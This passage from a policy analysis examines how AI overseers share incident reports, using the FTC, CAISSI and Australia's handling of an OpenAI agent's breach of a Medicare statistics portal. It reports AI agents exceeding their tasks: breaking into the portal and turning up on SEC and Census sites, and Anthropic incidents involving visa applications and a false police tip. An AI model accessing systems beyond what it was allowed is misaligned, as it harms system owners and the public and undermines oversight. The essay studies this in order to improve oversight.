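Ferguson helps lead the Force, so a developer's incident report to the Force could reach the enforcer even if CAISSI passes nothing on. The Force's leaders haven't said publicly that they keep the two roles apart.

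On this reasoning, CAISSI will most likely not volunteer its results but will share them if the White House tells it to. Curi's account of the demands does not mention CAISSI, but it does report that the FTC will later send demands to unnamed third-party AI organisations. If these include private groups that test models under nondisclosure agreements, those groups would be more exposed than CAISSI, because the FTC could demand their records without asking the president.

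The FTC may also have trouble sharing information with CAISSI. It can share what it collects with federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, but CAISSI does not enforce any law. The FTC could end up with the federal government's fullest record of AI incidents, while the government's testers at CAISSI would have to work without it.

### Promoters, enforcers and rival states

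Agencies mistrusted a recipient when its mission might lead it to use the information in a way they thought harmful, or when they doubted that it would do anything useful with it. In AI policy, promoting the industry conflicts with enforcing rules on it, sometimes within one body. Ferguson sits on the Force, but Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the group as apparently aimed more at advancing American leadership in the industry than at regulation. An enforcer may worry that such a group will play down bad news, and officials who want American companies to win may worry that an enforcer will slow those companies down.

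There is a little evidence of this from chip exports. ASPI's November digest cites a report that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressed his staff to speed up sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China despite warnings from other departments. If the report is right, those departments shared their concerns and Commerce set them aside. Officials whose warnings are set aside may not bother to share them the next time, just as New York Fed officials did not bother with the SEC. CAISSI is in a different part of Commerce, and nobody has shown that it has lost any information because of the bureau's conduct over chips.

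Crawford and Sobel's model predicts vague statements in these conditions. A body that wants quick releases might tell an enforcer that an AI model "met the standard" without giving the score. The enforcer could believe this, since even a cautious tester might say it, but it couldn't tell whether the AI model had passed comfortably or narrowly.

The difficulty is greater between rival governments because an incident report reveals what a country's models can do. If an American AI agent spread into Chinese networks, Washington would have a strong reason to warn Beijing, since silence could make the intrusion look like an attack, but an equally strong reason not to explain how the agent got in. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could probably carry the warning but not the explanation.

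### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November show how the news then moved through the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructs most of this timeline from them:

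| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Who newly knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mailed an inbox for tips from the public | Nobody in government |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff found the e-mail in a daily check | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal |
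| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw | The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The news reached the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach | The public |

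The dates when the directorate heard and when Services Australia contacted OpenAI come from *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), Bot Mutiny's online summary of reporting by the *Guardian* and others.

OpenAI caused most of the delay, since it knew for about four weeks before it wrote. But the government was responsible for the nine days after the e-mail. For the first five, the information stayed inside Services Australia. Its staff took almost 36 hours to see the e-mail and then four days, including a weekend, to confirm the problem. The agency seems to have been unable to act faster. Auditors had found in 2024 that its arrangements for cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The e-mail was also about a "security vulnerability", so the staff handled it as one.

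The other four days are more interesting because by 15 September two agencies knew that an AI agent had broken into a government system, but the AI Safety Institute, which exists to study such behaviour, did not. The dates alone don't show why, and nothing in the timeline suggests rivalry. Officials may have thought the breach too minor to share, or may not have thought of the institute. They may also have been embarrassed, because the government had failed to detect an intruder for almost three months, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

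The government ordered a rapid review and accepted its 18 recommendations on 10 November. It did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders can't see what the reviewers concluded about those four days.

An agency can know about something but not have the information in a form that lets it act. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, though they almost certainly knew about the matter, since the prime minister had announced it himself.

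### Incidents that look like something else

The Australian e-mail went to a cybersecurity inbox, Anthropic's visa applications involved a consular office, and its false tip reached a police force. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also turned up on SEC and Census Bureau websites, where the company says they saw only public information. None of the affected bodies is an AI overseer. Each would naturally treat its event as a software flaw, a visa fraud or a false report, and none would see that the events had anything in common.

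Curi and colleagues describe notices from Anthropic to the State Department and to the Force, but none from one agency to another. The Force's leaders told Anthropic to inform the other affected organisations itself. This avoids the risk that an agency will withhold the news, but it also makes what the government knows depend on the company whose conduct is in question.

A common incident format would help. It could have fields for the developer and model, what the company had asked the agent to do, which controls failed, which systems the agent touched and whether it was still running. A clerk who received a strange visa application could not fill in most of these fields, but the developer could, and a shared incident number would link their records.

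CAISSI is small and the number of incidents is growing, so it may not have enough people to read the forms. Burnham said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those attacks were by people using AI, not by agents acting on their own, but mostly the same specialists would have to examine both.

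### Proposals for sharing

A government could appoint a neutral recipient with no power to punish, as the FAA did when it let NASA collect pilots' reports. The recipient would remove the developer's name from each report and send the substance to every overseer. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots, so anyone who follows the industry could often guess the company from the date and the model's abilities. An overseer would also need to know which model is dangerous in order to stop it. The recipient could withhold the name unless the danger was continuing, which would protect developers in most cases but not in the most serious ones.

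Finding a neutral body is also hard. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology. A private organisation would be more independent, but the FTC could demand information from it, so developers could not rely on its promises of confidentiality unless a statute protected it.

A duty to notify other overseers would address the four-day delay in Australia. The time saved would depend on what triggered the duty. If Services Australia had been obliged to tell the AI Safety Institute as soon as its staff read the e-mail, the institute would have known on 11 September, eight days earlier than it did. A duty that began only when staff had confirmed the flaw would have saved four days. The earlier trigger would also send the institute every false alarm, and too many of those could make real flaws harder to notice. Confidentiality is another objection, because a developer that knows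 its report will automatically reach five agencies may write a shorter one. That matters less where the law requires the report and specifies its contents.

On the recommendation of a published review, Australia is considering whether to require companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time. The review creates no such duty yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It also suggests protecting companies that report promptly, modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules. Since 2024, these rules have restricted how agencies may use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. Regulators can't use it to pursue the company for civil breaches, but they can collect the same facts with their own powers.

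A hypothetical example shows what a ban on using reports for punishment might achieve. Suppose a developer would face a penalty of 100 if enforcers proved that an incident involved a violation. Enforcers discover and prove the violation 20 percent of the time if the developer stays silent, and 90 percent of the time if it reports the incident and they can use the report. If they can't use the report but can look for other evidence, they succeed 30 percent of the time, because they know from the report where to look.

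| Rule | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | Benefit needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers may use the report | 20 | 90 | More than 70 |
| Enforcers may not use it | 20 | 30 | More than 10 |
| Enforcers may not use it, and concealment adds 50 to the penalty | 30 | 30 | Anything above 0 |

The ban removes most of the incentive to withhold here, and the penalty for concealment counters the rest. Australia's plans come closest to the last row, but the existing rules do not stop police from using volunteered information to investigate crimes. The review also proposes exploring a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. If the new protection copies the old one, a company's own report could start a criminal investigation into it.

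Critics can fairly object that a ban shields careless companies. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks the people in charge should face criminal liability because it is almost impossible to fine such rich companies enough. If he is right about fines, a ban on using reports to impose them would remove little deterrence. A ban on using reports to prosecute executives would remove much more, and voters might not accept it after a serious accident.

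Joint staff would be a more modest reform. An expert on loan from CAISSI could tell FTC lawyers which documents to ask for without handing over any of CAISSI's own, and the FTC's statute already lets the president lend it employees from other departments. Such loans have had mixed results, as with the FBI officers at the CIA in 2000. A person on loan needs a clear duty, or at least a clear right, to report back. Loans also take experts away from testing teams that have too few, and developers may talk less freely to a team once one of its members has worked for the FTC.

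### The case for keeping overseers apart

Some separation between testing and enforcement is worth its drawbacks even if every official is honest and competent. A tester that cannot punish developers may find faults that nobody had looked for yet, and that a subpoena therefore would not have revealed. Australia could lose that advantage if it creates its planned regulator, which would both evaluate models and impose penalties.

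Separate overseers can also catch one another's mistakes. Suppose each of two testers has a 70 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 91 percent, but if one adopts the other's conclusion, the chance stays at 70 percent. They can keep most of this advantage by sharing results after each has reached its own conclusion, so it is a reason to delay sharing more than to refuse it.

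Security is another reason for caution about sharing, because a single collection of reports on the weaknesses of frontier models would be a valuable target for spies. In November the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, confirmed a "cyber campaign" against its systems, and an attack the same month locked British benefit claimants out of online services. Neither incident is known to have exposed AI incident reports, but an overseer that shares its most sensitive files with a foreign or domestic partner also has to rely on that partner's defences.

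Fast and wide sharing can overwhelm the people who have to respond. According to ASPI's digest of 13–20 November, Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that month that rushed fixes for software flaws found by AI models had temporarily overwhelmed systems. Leaving the flaws open might have been worse, but a recipient that can repair ten systems a day gains little from hearing about a hundred at once unless somebody tells it which to repair first.

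An agency that shares a file can lose track of it. At least 10 Australian federal agencies have given information to the country's criminal intelligence commission, which supports a task force against fraud in public payments. According to IBTimes UK's *Australian Government Agencies Shared Citizens' Bank, Welfare, and Tax Data*, neither the tax office nor Centrelink, the welfare service, knew whether the commission had put their records into software made by Palantir, a data-analysis company. The transfers may all have been lawful, but an AI overseer that couldn't say where a developer's confidential report had gone would have trouble persuading the developer to send another.
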